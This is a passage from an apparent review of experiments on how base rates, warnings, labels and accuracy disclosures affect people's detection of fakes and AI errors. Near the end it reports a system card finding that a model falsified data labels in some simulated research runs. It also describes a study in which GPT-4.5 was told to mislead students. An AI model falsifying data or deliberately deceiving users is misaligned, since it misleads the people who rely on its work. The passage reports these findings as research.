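Study 2 was a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an online platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the study's six authors, Epping and Duhaime, list an affiliation with Centaur Labs, the company behind the platform. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its labelling methods work.

The 290 participants each judged at least 200 images. A third of the images were gold-standard items, for which participants saw the correct answer after responding. The researchers knew the answers for the remaining images but did not show them to participants, and 20% of these images were blasts. Among the gold-standard items, the researchers set the share of blasts at either 20% or 50%. Some participants answered yes or no, and others used a slider to state the probability that the cell was a blast. The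 platform randomly assigned its users to one of the four combinations of blast share and answer format.

With 50% blasts in the feedback, participants missed fewer blasts among the unlabelled images and raised more false alarms, which made the two kinds of error more evenly balanced. This supports the idea that labellers learn a base rate from feedback and apply it to other items. But the overall share of blasts also rose, from 20% to 30%, because a third of the images were gold-standard items. The scoring changed too, with only gold-standard items counting towards the prizes. In the yes-or-no contests, someone who called every cell a non-blast would have scored 80% with the first set of gold-standard items and only 50% with the second, so participants who wanted to win had a good reason to call cells blasts more readily.

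Both explanations are useful to a company that wants fewer misses, because it can choose its gold-standard items without changing the stream it has to label. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of these items. One is for feedback, with a prevalence chosen to correct the labellers' bias. The other is for measuring performance and should match the real stream, as an audit set would need to.

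### Correcting the probabilities

Participants who stated probabilities made another remedy possible. If a labeller says "30%" for cells that turn out to be blasts 60% of the time, the platform can learn this from her gold-standard items and adjust her other answers. Epping and colleagues used a straight-line correction to the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

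Here p is the stated probability and f(p) is the corrected one. The parameter β adds the same amount to the log-odds of every answer, as a change in the base rate does. The parameter α moves answers away from 50% if it is greater than one, or towards 50% if it is less. The researchers chose the values of α and β that best fitted the known answers. For example, with α = 2 and β = 2.25, a stated 36% becomes 75%, while a stated 10% stays at about 10%.

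They first corrected each participant separately. They then averaged nine randomly chosen judgments for each image to form a crowd label, and in one version they corrected the crowd labels as well. An answer above 50% counted as "blast". With 20% blasts in the feedback, the error rates were as follows:

| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, yes-or-no or probability answers | 35–40% | 10–15% |
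| Individuals, after individual correction | 58% | about 3% |
| Crowd of nine, yes-or-no answers | 28% | below 3% |
| Crowd of nine, after individual correction only | about 55% | below 3% |
| Crowd of nine, after individual and crowd correction | about 9% | about 3% |

The crowd's miss rate was also much lower with uncorrected probabilities than with yes-or-no answers. A "no" can mean that the labeller thinks the chance of a blast is 5% or 45%, whereas a probability shows which.

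Correcting individuals alone made misses much more common. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person answered too few gold-standard items for a stable correction and that the method overcorrects when targets are rare. The earlier theory offers another explanation. If only 20% of cells are blasts and a labeller isn't very good at recognising them, a well-calibrated probability will seldom exceed 50%. A correct adjustment will therefore lower many of her answers and turn hits into misses. The rates in the table imply a d′ of roughly 1.5 before the individual correction and 1.7 after it, so most of the change was in the criterion.

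Averaging creates a different problem. Suppose three labellers with independent evidence each give a well-calibrated 36% for the same image. The base rate gives odds of 1 to 4 that the cell is a blast, so an answer of 36% means each labeller's evidence multiplied those odds by 2.25. Combining the evidence from all three multiplies the odds by 2.25 three times, giving about 2.85 to 1, or a probability of 74%. But the average of their answers is still 36%, so the crowd label is "non-blast".

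The data look much like this. Among images whose crowd labels were between about 29% and 43% after individual correction only, roughly three in four were blasts. The crowd correction raised many of these labels above 50%, which is why misses fell so far with so few extra false alarms. In 1,000 images with 200 blasts, the corrected crowd would miss about 18 blasts and wrongly flag about 24 of the other 800 images. A crowd of nine giving yes-or-no answers would miss 56 blasts.

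As long as α is positive, the correction leaves the images in the same order and changes only where the 50% line falls, so it separates blasts from non-blasts no better than the averages it starts from. The better discrimination comes from combining nine people's judgments, and the correction moves the threshold to where that discrimination is useful. With the correction, the miss rate fell sharply as the crowd grew, whereas it did not improve steadily without it.

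Epping and colleagues then trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new images. The classifiers mostly reproduced the labellers' pattern of errors. Those trained on yes-or-no crowd labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% that the labels missed. Among the classifiers trained with 20% blasts in the feedback, those trained on fully corrected crowd labels missed the fewest. But every classifier's probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels it had learned from, so a company would still need to check the finished classifier's calibration.

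These results come from one task with clear answers and only two levels of feedback. The pharmacy would also need several reviewers for each answer and enough gold-standard items to fit the correction. If half of the gold-standard items were wrong answers, but only 5% of the assistant's answers were wrong, the correction would overstate the log-odds of an error by 2.94 for every answer. The pharmacy could subtract 2.94, then choose a cutoff based on the harm of a missed error, instead of flagging only answers with more than a 50% chance of being wrong.

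## Experiments on AI-made media

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, also varied how common the targets were, but their participants, unlike the students who labelled blood cells, weren't told how many to expect. In June 2023 the researchers showed 1,006 Americans 20 short speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, as transcripts, silent videos with subtitles, audio clips or videos with sound. Some participants saw 4 fakes among the 20 speeches and the others saw 16. They judged each speech real or fake, and learned the answers only at the end.

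People who saw 16 fakes were 7.2 points more accurate on real speeches than people who saw 4, and 5.8 points less accurate on fakes. So they called speeches fake less readily when fakes were common. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. The regression results that Groh and colleagues give in their preprint imply roughly these rates, if the four formats were equally common:

| Fakes among 20 speeches | Fakes caught | Real speeches called fake | Accuracy | Precision | d′ | c |
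|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 35% | 66% | 33% | 0.85 | −0.03 |
| 16 | 62% | 28% | 64% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Sensitivity was about the same in both groups, and the criterion was slightly higher in the group with more fakes, where it should have been lower. With a d′ near 0.87, the criterion that maximises accuracy is about 1.6 when a fifth of the speeches are fake and −1.6 when four-fifths are. Someone who answered "real" every time in the first group, or "fake" every time in the second, would have scored 80%.

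Groh and colleagues suggest that people don't expect a very high rate of fakes, and therefore say "fake" less often than they would in a balanced set. The shift also resembles the category widening that Levari and colleagues found. Participants had little chance to learn the true rate, because they got no feedback and their own answers were a poor guide to it. By the estimates above, the first group called 41% of speeches fake and the second 55%, although the true shares were 20% and 80%. The rate also didn't significantly change how long they spent on each speech, so there is no sign that it changed how hard they looked.

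This experiment tested the experienced base rate. Neither group read a figure for the base rate, so the result is not evidence against stating one.

### Why the paper's first experiment can't serve as the comparison

In Experiment 1, in spring 2021, Groh and colleagues did tell the 501 participants that half of the speeches were fake, and they repeated this with each speech. Participants judged videos with sound correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 74% in Experiment 3. The stated rate may not explain the difference, because the experiments differed in several other ways. Participants in Experiment 1 also found out after each answer whether they were right, and the most accurate 1% earned a bonus. Above all, the fakes in Experiment 1 used actors imitating the presidents' voices, whereas those in Experiment 3 had improved video and synthetic voices.

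The better fakes probably explain most of the drop. Accuracy on transcripts, where neither voices nor pictures could matter, was 57% in Experiment 1 and 58% in Experiment 3. Experiment 2, which had no stated rate and no feedback, reused the real videos from Experiment 1. Participants recognised 86% of them, compared with 85% in Experiment 1. They recognised 83% of the improved fakes with actors' voices, compared with 87% of the original fakes, but only 72% of the fakes with synthetic voices.

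These comparisons are only suggestive, since the participants were different people. (Visitors who found Experiment 1 online on their own scored 43% on the transcripts.) Feedback may also have helped a little. Accuracy rose by 0.12 points with each speech in Experiment 1, or about four points over all 32, but didn't change significantly during Experiments 2 and 3. To isolate the effect of stating the rate, researchers would have to show everyone the same speeches, without feedback, and tell a random half of the participants the true share of fakes.

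### General warnings

Warning people that fakes exist is like telling them a base rate without the number. It may also make them start looking for fakes, an effect that most experiments on lies couldn't test.

Experiment 5 by Groh and colleagues comes closest to testing this. In December 2023, 200 people wrote down whatever came to mind about ten speeches, without being asked about authenticity. Some first watched an obvious deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses change shape. This made them 7.4 percentage points more likely to voice suspicion about fabricated speeches and 6.3 points more likely to do so about real ones. Only the second increase was statistically significant, and it was large in relative terms because people seldom voiced suspicion about real speeches (6% of the time for videos with sound).

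Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, describe two earlier studies of warnings about deepfake videos. In both, the warnings made viewers more sceptical of both real and fake videos, because viewers couldn't reliably tell them apart.

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues measured sensitivity and bias separately in *Echoes of Doubt* (2025). In November 2023, they assigned 897 Canadian adults to one of three groups. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to produce political disinformation. The video's example was a fabricated report that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. A second group watched a video about making art with the same tools, and a control group watched no video. Everyone then saw eight news items, four genuine and four AI-generated, and said whether each event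 had happened.

The disinformation video raised the odds of a "fake" answer by 16% compared with the control group, which is about four percentage points when the starting rate is near one half. The effect didn't differ between genuine and fake news. Average d′ was 0.12 in the control group and 0.14 in the disinformation group, so people could barely tell the two kinds of news apart with or without the warning. The evidence for a shift in bias isn't strong. The shift appeared when Tulin and colleagues analysed individual answers, but the groups didn't differ significantly in the bias index c (p = .117). People who had watched the art video fell between the other two groups and didn't differ significantly from either.

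A warning about language models had a better result. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 Americans to rate the accuracy of 18 answers from GPT-3.5 on a five-point scale. Six answers were genuine, six contained a minor hallucination (a fabrication by the model) and six a major one. For example, where a genuine answer described something as white, the minor hallucination changed it to "pale violet" and the major one to neon green. For half of the participants, every answer came with a notice that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

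| Type of answer | Mean rating without notice | Mean rating with notice | Rated inaccurate without notice | Rated inaccurate with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The notice lowered ratings of false answers but did not change ratings of genuine ones, so it helped people tell the two apart rather than just making them more suspicious in general. The improvement was small, and even with the notice, people failed to mark two-thirds of the minor hallucinations as inaccurate. The notice also did not make them less willing to like or share false answers.

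The most likely reason this warning helped when the Canadian one didn't is that many of the false answers contained claims a careful reader could recognise as absurd, whereas the Canadian participants had little to go on even if they looked closely. Nahar and colleagues similarly note of their own sample that motivation can't improve detection without ability or prior knowledge. The notice also appeared beside every answer, while the Canadian video was shown once, before the task.

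The researchers got the model to fabricate on purpose by presenting the request as a game, so this result may not hold for its ordinary mistakes, which may be less conspicuous. The share of false answers was also high, at two-thirds, but that matters less here than it did for the scam training, because the notice didn't make people distrust genuine answers. If the same were true at the pharmacy, where 5% of answers are wrong, a notice would catch a few more errors with almost no downside. But reviewers there would see it all day, for months, and a session of about 15 minutes can't show whether they would keep reading it.

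### How old the fakes are

Each detection rate applies only to the media tested. Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, tested 1,276 people on images, audio and video made with publicly available tools, in a format that imitated a social media feed. They avoided some conditions common in earlier experiments, including telling participants what percentage of items would be synthetic, because people browsing the internet don't have that information.

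| Media | Date | Fakes recognised | Genuine items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential videos with actors' voices (Groh and colleagues) | Spring 2021 | 87% | 85% |
| Improved videos with actors' voices (Groh and colleagues) | June 2023 | 83% | 86% |
| Improved videos with synthetic voices (Groh and colleagues) | June 2023 | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 answers, minor and major hallucinations, no notice (Nahar and colleagues) | January 2024 | 25% and 48% | about 72% |
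| Images, audio and video from public tools (Cooke and colleagues) | Published 2024 | 39% | 65% |

The last row implies a d′ of only about 0.1 and a bias towards answering "authentic" (criterion about 0.33). People who called themselves highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, hardly better than the 51.1% of people who had never heard of it.

The rows don't form a trend line. Trump and Biden are among the most familiar speakers in the world, and the participants who judged their speeches could concentrate on one clip at a time. Cooke and colleagues attribute their low figures partly to the feed-like conditions. The cleanest comparison is within Experiment 2, where the same people saw fakes with both kinds of voice and did 11 points worse on those with synthetic voices. None of these experiments used media made in 2026, and Cooke and colleagues warned when they published that detection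 might already be worse than they had measured.

### Labels on single items

If people can't recognize AI-made media, a platform can label it "AI-generated". Such a label applies to a specific item, so unlike a general warning, it could in principle improve sensitivity. Whether it does depends on what people are trying to detect. The label shows how an image or text was made, but readers usually want to know whether its claims are true.

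Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested image labels with 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Everyone judged the claims in the same 24 social media posts. Half of the images were AI-generated and half were human-made, and half of the claims in each set were false. One group saw no labels. A second group saw a label on every AI-generated image, and in a third group a third of the posts were mislabelled, so that some AI images had no label and some human-made ones had one. The main analysis compared the first group with the other two combined:

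| Post | What happened when the platform used labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | People rejected it more often |
| True claim, AI-generated image | People believed it less often |
| False claim, human-made image | People believed it more often |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant change |

People seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that it was true. The benefit was modest, with people rejecting 85% of false claims when the AI image was labelled and 82% when it had no label. Their ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from a d′ of 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them (p = .046).

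The design made a result like this likely. AI images accompanied true and false claims equally often, so the label contained no information about truth, and relying on it could only reduce accuracy. The same habit would help in a real feed if most AI images there accompany false claims, but the experiment can't show how often they do. The researchers found too few true posts with AI images on fact-checking sites and had to rewrite captions to make them true, but those sites collect doubtful posts and are a poor sample of what people see.

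Labels on text have had mixed effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that adults in a UK probability sample thought an article less accurate when it had an AI label, but notes that only some earlier experiments found this effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated argument about a public policy. The argument was about equally persuasive whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody. Readers may therefore think a text less accurate because of an AI label and still be persuaded by it.

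### What a missing label implies

The higher belief in false claims with human-made images resembles the implied truth effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite work by Pennycook and others in which warnings on some false stories made people trust stories without warnings more, as if those had passed a fact check.

Some extra trust is reasonable. Suppose a platform labels 60% of AI-made fakes and never labels a genuine image by mistake. If 200 of 1,000 images are fakes, it labels 120 of them. The other 880 images have no label, and 80 of those are fakes, so the chance that an unlabelled image is fake is 9.1%, down from 20%. In general, if p is the base rate of fakes, s the share of fakes that the platform labels and f the share of genuine images that it labels by mistake,

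$$\text{odds that an unlabelled item is fake} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

With these figures, a missing label multiplies the odds by 0.4, whatever the base rate. What that means for a viewer depends a great deal on the base rate:

| Fakes in the stream | Unlabelled fakes, per 1,000 images | All unlabelled images | Chance that an unlabelled image is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 970 | 2% |
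| 20% | 80 | 880 | 9% |
| 50% | 200 | 700 | 29% |
| 80% | 320 | 520 | 62% |

Someone who doesn't know the base rate can't tell how far to trust an unlabelled image, because when most images in a stream are fake, most of the unlabelled ones are still fake.

Viewers who go too far and believe every unlabelled image may still do better than they did without labels. At the rates that Cooke and colleagues measured, a viewer without labels would catch 78 of the 200 fakes and wrongly reject about 283 of the 800 genuine images. A viewer who simply followed the labels would catch 120 fakes and reject no genuine images. If she also judged the unlabelled images at her old rates, she would catch another 31 fakes but again wrongly reject about 283 genuine images. She loses little by giving up her own judgement because it barely distinguishes fakes from genuine images, but a more discerning viewer would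 lose more. This calculation also assumes that the fakes the labeller misses are no harder to spot than the rest, and they may well be harder.

The pharmacy faces the same problem if it installs a program that marks 60% of the assistant's wrong answers and none of the correct ones. In the earlier example, a five-minute check was worthwhile when more than 8.3% of answers were wrong. That threshold now applies to the unmarked answers, whose error rate reaches 8.3% only if at least 18.5% of all answers are wrong. A reviewer who expected 10% of all answers to be wrong would have checked everything before the program was installed, but can now reasonably pass every unmarked answer unread, and about 4% of those will be wrong. To decide well, she needs to know both the assistant's error rate and the share of errors that the program catches. If she believes that the program catches 60% of errors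 when it catches only 10%, more than 9% of the answers she passes unread will be wrong, which is above the threshold for checking them.

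## Experiments that tell people how accurate an AI is

Telling people that an AI is right 90% of the time also tells them that it is wrong 10% of the time. An experiment that gives people an AI's accuracy therefore comes close to testing the pharmacy's banner, because participants read a rate and then decide which of the AI's answers to accept.

In earlier experiments, people relied on an AI more when its stated or observed accuracy was higher. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) summarises this work, which includes studies by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) and by He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023).

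People can rely on an AI more without getting better at detecting its errors. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions, and a reviewer whose ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones (d′) is 1 wants to judge as many answers correctly as possible. If she learns that the AI is right 54% of the time, her best threshold is 0.16, at which she rejects 63% of its wrong answers and 25% of its correct ones. If she learns that it is right 89% of the time, her best threshold is 2.09, at which she rejects 6% of the wrong answers and hardly any correct ones. Agreeing more with the better AI helps her judge more answers correctly, but she misses nearly all of its errors. An experiment therefore has to measure both hits (wrong answers rejected) and false alarms (correct answers rejected) to show whether an accuracy figure helps people find errors.

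### The missing direct test

A direct test would give all reviewers the same AI answers, tell a random half of them the true error rate, and compare how often each group flagged wrong answers (hits) and correct ones (false alarms). The test wouldn't need to be very large. At the usual standards of statistical power, detecting a fall in the hit rate from 50% to 40% takes about 390 judgments of wrong answers per group. If each reviewer judged 40 answers, two of them wrong, each group would need about 195 people, or somewhat more because judgments by the same person tend to be similar.

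Two recent papers suggest that few, if any, experiments have directly tested whether telling people how accurate an AI is helps them detect its errors or deception. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) tabulates 18 studies of how people deal with AI errors. The cues in those studies include warnings, highlighted text, sources and descriptions of where a system tends to fail, but not an overall error rate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies of persuasion by language models had not systematically varied the model's stated or observed accuracy. Neither paper rules out a direct test in another field.

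Blanchard and colleagues also separate three things that such a test could measure: whether people suspect an answer, whether they check it, and whether it still affects their decision. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of a language-model judge for teaching videos, shows how much these can differ. The researchers planted errors among the AI's ratings, and experts said how much they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings, which implies a d′ of about 1.1. But when they could revise their own ratings, they changed 21% of those where the AI was wrong and 17% of those where it was right. Revisions alone would have suggested that the experts could hardly tell the AI's errors from its correct ratings.

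### Disclosing how good an AI adviser is

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, randomised whether participants learned how accurate an AI was. The AI advised participants on whether other people were lying, so they had to consider whether it was mistaken, not whether it was deceiving them.

The study used transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. The 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth in each, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. They then saw GPT-4's guess for each transcript and could keep their own or adopt the AI's. The researchers chose the transcripts so that GPT-4 was right in one, two or three of the five. Before deciding, half of the groups were told this figure, in words such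 as "one of the five sets, which is equal to a 20% accuracy rate".

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, not told | Switched to the AI's guess, told | Change in accuracy, not told | Change in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | 0 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy followed all three advisers about equally often. Those who knew it relied less on the two weaker advisers, but disclosure made no significant difference with the best one. Bhattacharya and colleagues explain this by what people expected. Participants who didn't know the figure thought on average that the AI had got three of the five right, so 60% matched expectations. The lower figures fell below them, so people relied on the AI less. No adviser was more accurate than people expected,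 so the experiment can't show whether learning of one would have made them follow the AI more.

The researchers conclude that disclosure protected people from the worst adviser, but the evidence is mixed. After participants saw the AI's guesses, accuracy fell significantly in the group without disclosure, by five percentage points, and didn't fall in the informed group. However, the two groups ended up about equally accurate, at 26% and 25%, because the group without disclosure happened to start higher. The informed group was significantly more accurate at the end only with the 40% adviser, by 44% to 38%.

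Disclosure could have helped participants by making them follow a poor adviser less often, or by making them better at picking out its wrong guesses. The totals fit the first explanation. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, and people chose at random which of the AI's differing guesses to adopt, the switching rates in the table would have changed accuracy by about −4, 0 and +8 points without disclosure, and by about −1, 0 and +8 points with it. All six figures are within three points of the actual changes. So there is little sign that knowing the AI's accuracy helped anyone see which guesses were wrong. The theory would predict this, because the disclosed figure is the same for every guess.

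The figure was useful mainly because it helped people tell one adviser from another. For a company choosing between three systems, an accuracy rate is informative in the same way as a category rate. The pharmacy has only one assistant, so the relevant comparison is between the assistant and the reviewer's own judgement.

People are poor at comparing their own accuracy with an adviser's. In the groups with the best adviser, participants were about 60% confident in their own guesses on average, but only 37% of those guesses were right. Some people also switched to an adviser's guesses after reading that it was right 20% of the time, which is worse than picking a contestant at random.

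The disclosed figure was also more reliable than most real accuracy figures, because it described exactly the five guesses the participant saw. A banner normally reports how a system did on other questions in the past.

### Overall accuracy alongside confidence

Loconte and colleagues asked 373 participants to judge ten written accounts of experiences such as car accidents and surgery, half of them deceptive. An invented AI classified each account as truthful or deceptive and gave its confidence on a scale. Half of the participants read that the AI was 54% accurate, and the others read that it was 89% accurate. The predictions each group saw were correct at about the stated rate.

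Participants followed the more accurate AI more closely, but not closely enough. People who judge lies from speech or writing typically have a d′ of about 0.2. Someone with so little skill should overrule an AI that is right 89% of the time only when her own impression is more than ten standard deviations from neutral, which in practice never happens. With an AI that is right 54% of the time, 0.8 standard deviations would be enough. Human involvement either worsened the AI's performance or had no effect. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to participants overestimating their own ability. They also cite an earlier study in which people who could adjust the predictions of a 69%-accurate algorithm reduced its accuracy to chance.

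People departed from the AI's predictions most when it was most confident, especially when it called an account deceptive. This may partly be because a very confident prediction lies near the end of the scale, so a cautious person who moves every rating towards the middle will move that one furthest. But that wouldn't explain why people departed more from predictions of deception than from predictions of honesty. The researchers suggest that people presume honesty and that wrongly calling someone a liar has harmful social consequences.

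Distrusting the AI's confidence was not a mistake either, because the researchers assigned confidence levels at random. A high-confidence prediction was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. Participants had no way to know this, but those who ignored the confidence display and relied on the AI's overall accuracy would have done best.

Some people also didn't remember the figure. Of the 427 participants who passed an earlier attention check, 52 couldn't pick out the AI's accuracy from six options at the end of a short task. The researchers excluded them, which is reasonable in a study of how people use the figure, but a pharmacy would still have to rely on staff who had stopped noticing its banner.

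Both groups saw a figure, so the experiment can't show what happens without one. Other experiments that use an accuracy statement as background have the same problem. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), for example, told participants that an AI was right 85% of the time and might miss images that looked easy. The second statement was meant to stop them losing trust after a single bad recommendation. A banner designed for the same purpose might make reviewers more forgiving of errors they notice.

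### Flags before and after the evidence

The effect of a statistic can depend on when people see it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) tested this in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, using clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants talk briefly and then secretly choose to split a prize or steal it. Nearly all say they will split, but 46% steal.

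In the first experiment, people predicted the choice correctly 53.5% of the time. An algorithm that used facial expressions, speech, age and the size of the prize was right 65.6% of the time. In the second, 597 people each watched 20 clips. One group saw no flags. The other two groups saw flags from the algorithm on four clips, two with a very high predicted chance of stealing and two with a very low one. Three of the four flags were correct. One of these groups saw each flag before the clip, and the other saw it afterwards.

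| | No flags | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the flag indicated splitting | 63% | 67% | 63% |
| Correct when the flag indicated stealing | 41% | 61% | 47% |
| Correct on clips without a flag | 55% | 58% | 56% |

Showing the flags first raised accuracy on the flagged clips from about 52% without flags to 64%. Showing them afterwards raised it to only 55%, which was not a significant gain. Some of the first increase was luck, because the group that saw flags first was already three points more accurate before any flag appeared. People would have scored 75% if they had followed every flag.

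People who watched the clips before seeing the flags formed an opinion and then tended to keep it. In that group, 40% said they had relied only on their own beliefs for flagged clips, compared with 17% of those who saw the flags first. The timing didn't change how long people watched, so early flags don't seem to have made them lazy. The tendency to keep a first opinion may also explain why participants in the *To Tell the Truth* experiment adopted so few of the AI's guesses, since they had all committed to their own beforehand.

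Giving advice earlier isn't always better, because early advice has more influence and so does more harm when it is wrong. Averages over all flagged clips don't show how people reacted to the wrong flags. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, cite an experiment in which physicians did best when an AI's advice came after their own initial diagnosis. In Fu and Hanaki's own experiment, participants estimated how much of a news article a person had written, then received advice from ChatGPT or from other people. They relied more on ChatGPT, but their estimates improved mainly when they relied on good advice.

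Serra-Garcia and Gneezy did not tell participants how accurate the flags were, because people who see flags online rarely know. Participants believed that flags for splitting were right about 62% of the time and flags for stealing about 58%. The algorithm's actual rates for such predictions were 79% and 64%. Participants who thought the flags were more accurate followed them more, so telling people the true rates might have made their judgments more accurate. That would have supplied the missing test of telling people that an AI is more accurate than they think, although it would have tested trust in a detector, not in a system whose own answers are under suspicion.

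### Learning an AI's accuracy from experience

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI itself produced the falsehoods, but participants had to work out its accuracy for themselves. In the first of the four experiments, 123 students answered two-choice questions on physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an "advisor", GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer and allowed it to make false statements.

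For each student, the adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the student learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the student's own answer and was right about half of the time, regardless of its earlier record. Students then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how often it had been wrong and how likely it was that its false statements were accidental errors or that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

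| Adviser's record | Students who adopted its fifth answer | How often it was wrong | Accidental errors | Instructed to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Never right | 61% | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Students clearly learned which advisers were unreliable and relied on them less, as a base rate should make them do. But they didn't learn to recognise a false argument, and did no better than chance at telling an adviser's false answers from its true ones. In the fifth conversation, students across all three groups rejected 18% of the false answers and 24% of the true ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

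A good record also misled students. Of the 24 whose adviser had been right four times and then argued for a false answer, 96% believed it. Most students whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row still accepted a fifth wrong answer. They had started out unsure of their own answer to that question, which Jones and colleagues think made them easier to persuade.

Students could tell that an adviser was often wrong, but not why. Those with the worst adviser gave accidental error and deliberate instruction nearly the same rating as explanations for its mistakes, although the researchers had instructed the adviser to mislead them.

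Students needed feedback to tell helpful advisers from unhelpful ones. According to the paper's summary of all four experiments, students who received feedback followed helpful advisers 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without it, they followed helpful advisers 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%. Outside the laboratory, people often ask an AI questions because they don't know the answers, so they may never find out how often it is wrong. The strongest case for stating an AI's error rate is that people may have no other way to learn it. Jones and colleagues didn't test whether a sentence such as "this adviser is usually wrong" would have had the same effect as four rounds of feedback. A single sentence may well be less vivid, but people would see it before acting on any bad advice.

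People can also respond to an AI's errors by using it less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people work with an AI that drew diagrams and made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. Those who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easy tasks didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. If a pharmacist stops using an unreliable assistant, fewer wrong answers reach patients, but the pharmacist hasn't become better at spotting them.

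### Confidence in individual answers

A reviewer could use a confidence score for each answer to decide which answers to doubt, which isn't possible with only an overall accuracy figure. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives half of its answers a confidence score of 99% and the rest 91%, and both scores are accurate. The reviewer could then use the scores exactly like the separate error rates for storage and dose answers, and catch 40 of the 50 errors in a thousand answers instead of 35.

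Suppose the assistant shows the same two scores but assigns them at random, so that 5% of the answers are wrong at either score. A reviewer who trusts the scores will need strong evidence to call a "99%" answer wrong, but little to call a "91%" answer wrong. With the same sensitivity and losses as in the earlier example, she will catch only 25 errors and raise 270 false alarms. Her total loss is then about 747 units, compared with 586 without scores and about 453 with accurate ones. The overall figure of 95% is correct in all three cases, so checking it wouldn't reveal that the scores are random.

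Language models also express confidence in words. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that participants relied on confidently phrased answers 65% of the time on average. The paper combined that rate with how often each model was overconfident to estimate the risk that a person would rely on a confidently phrased wrong answer. The risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study, and 40% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

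Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model's explanations were made to reflect its internal confidence. This narrowed the gap between how confident users were in its answers and how accurate the answers were. The result suggests that part of the problem is that a model's internal state can contain information about its likely errors that its usual prose leaves out.

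Users get better at detecting errors only if their confidence falls more on wrong answers than on right ones. Lowering their confidence equally in every answer could close the gap without helping them find any errors.

Experiments on other features of AI answers show the same contrast. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested 308 people on factual questions. People relied more on both correct and incorrect answers when the model explained them. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check sources, and a contradiction is evidence against the particular answer that contains it.

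Blanchard and colleagues reach a similar view in their review, where general warnings about a system's weaknesses had weak and mixed effects. But in one set of experiments, describing the kinds of cases where an AI tends to fail improved error checking and appropriate reliance in three domains. For the pharmacy, this suggests that a notice that the assistant often gets children's doses wrong would work better than one that reads "5% of this assistant's answers are wrong".

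## How AI systems differ from human senders

Before a pharmacy can warn reviewers about its AI assistant's errors in children's doses, someone has to measure how often the assistant makes them. This is possible because a language model can answer the same question thousands of times with no memory of its earlier answers. Nobody can measure an individual human liar this way, because a person asked to describe the same holiday a thousand times would remember the earlier answers and adjust the later ones.

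Large samples can also reveal behaviour that a small test would miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released that September, includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would most likely have found no false labels. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, so its true rate under that prompt is probably below 0.015%.

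These figures are precise, but each describes one narrow situation.

### How much error rates vary

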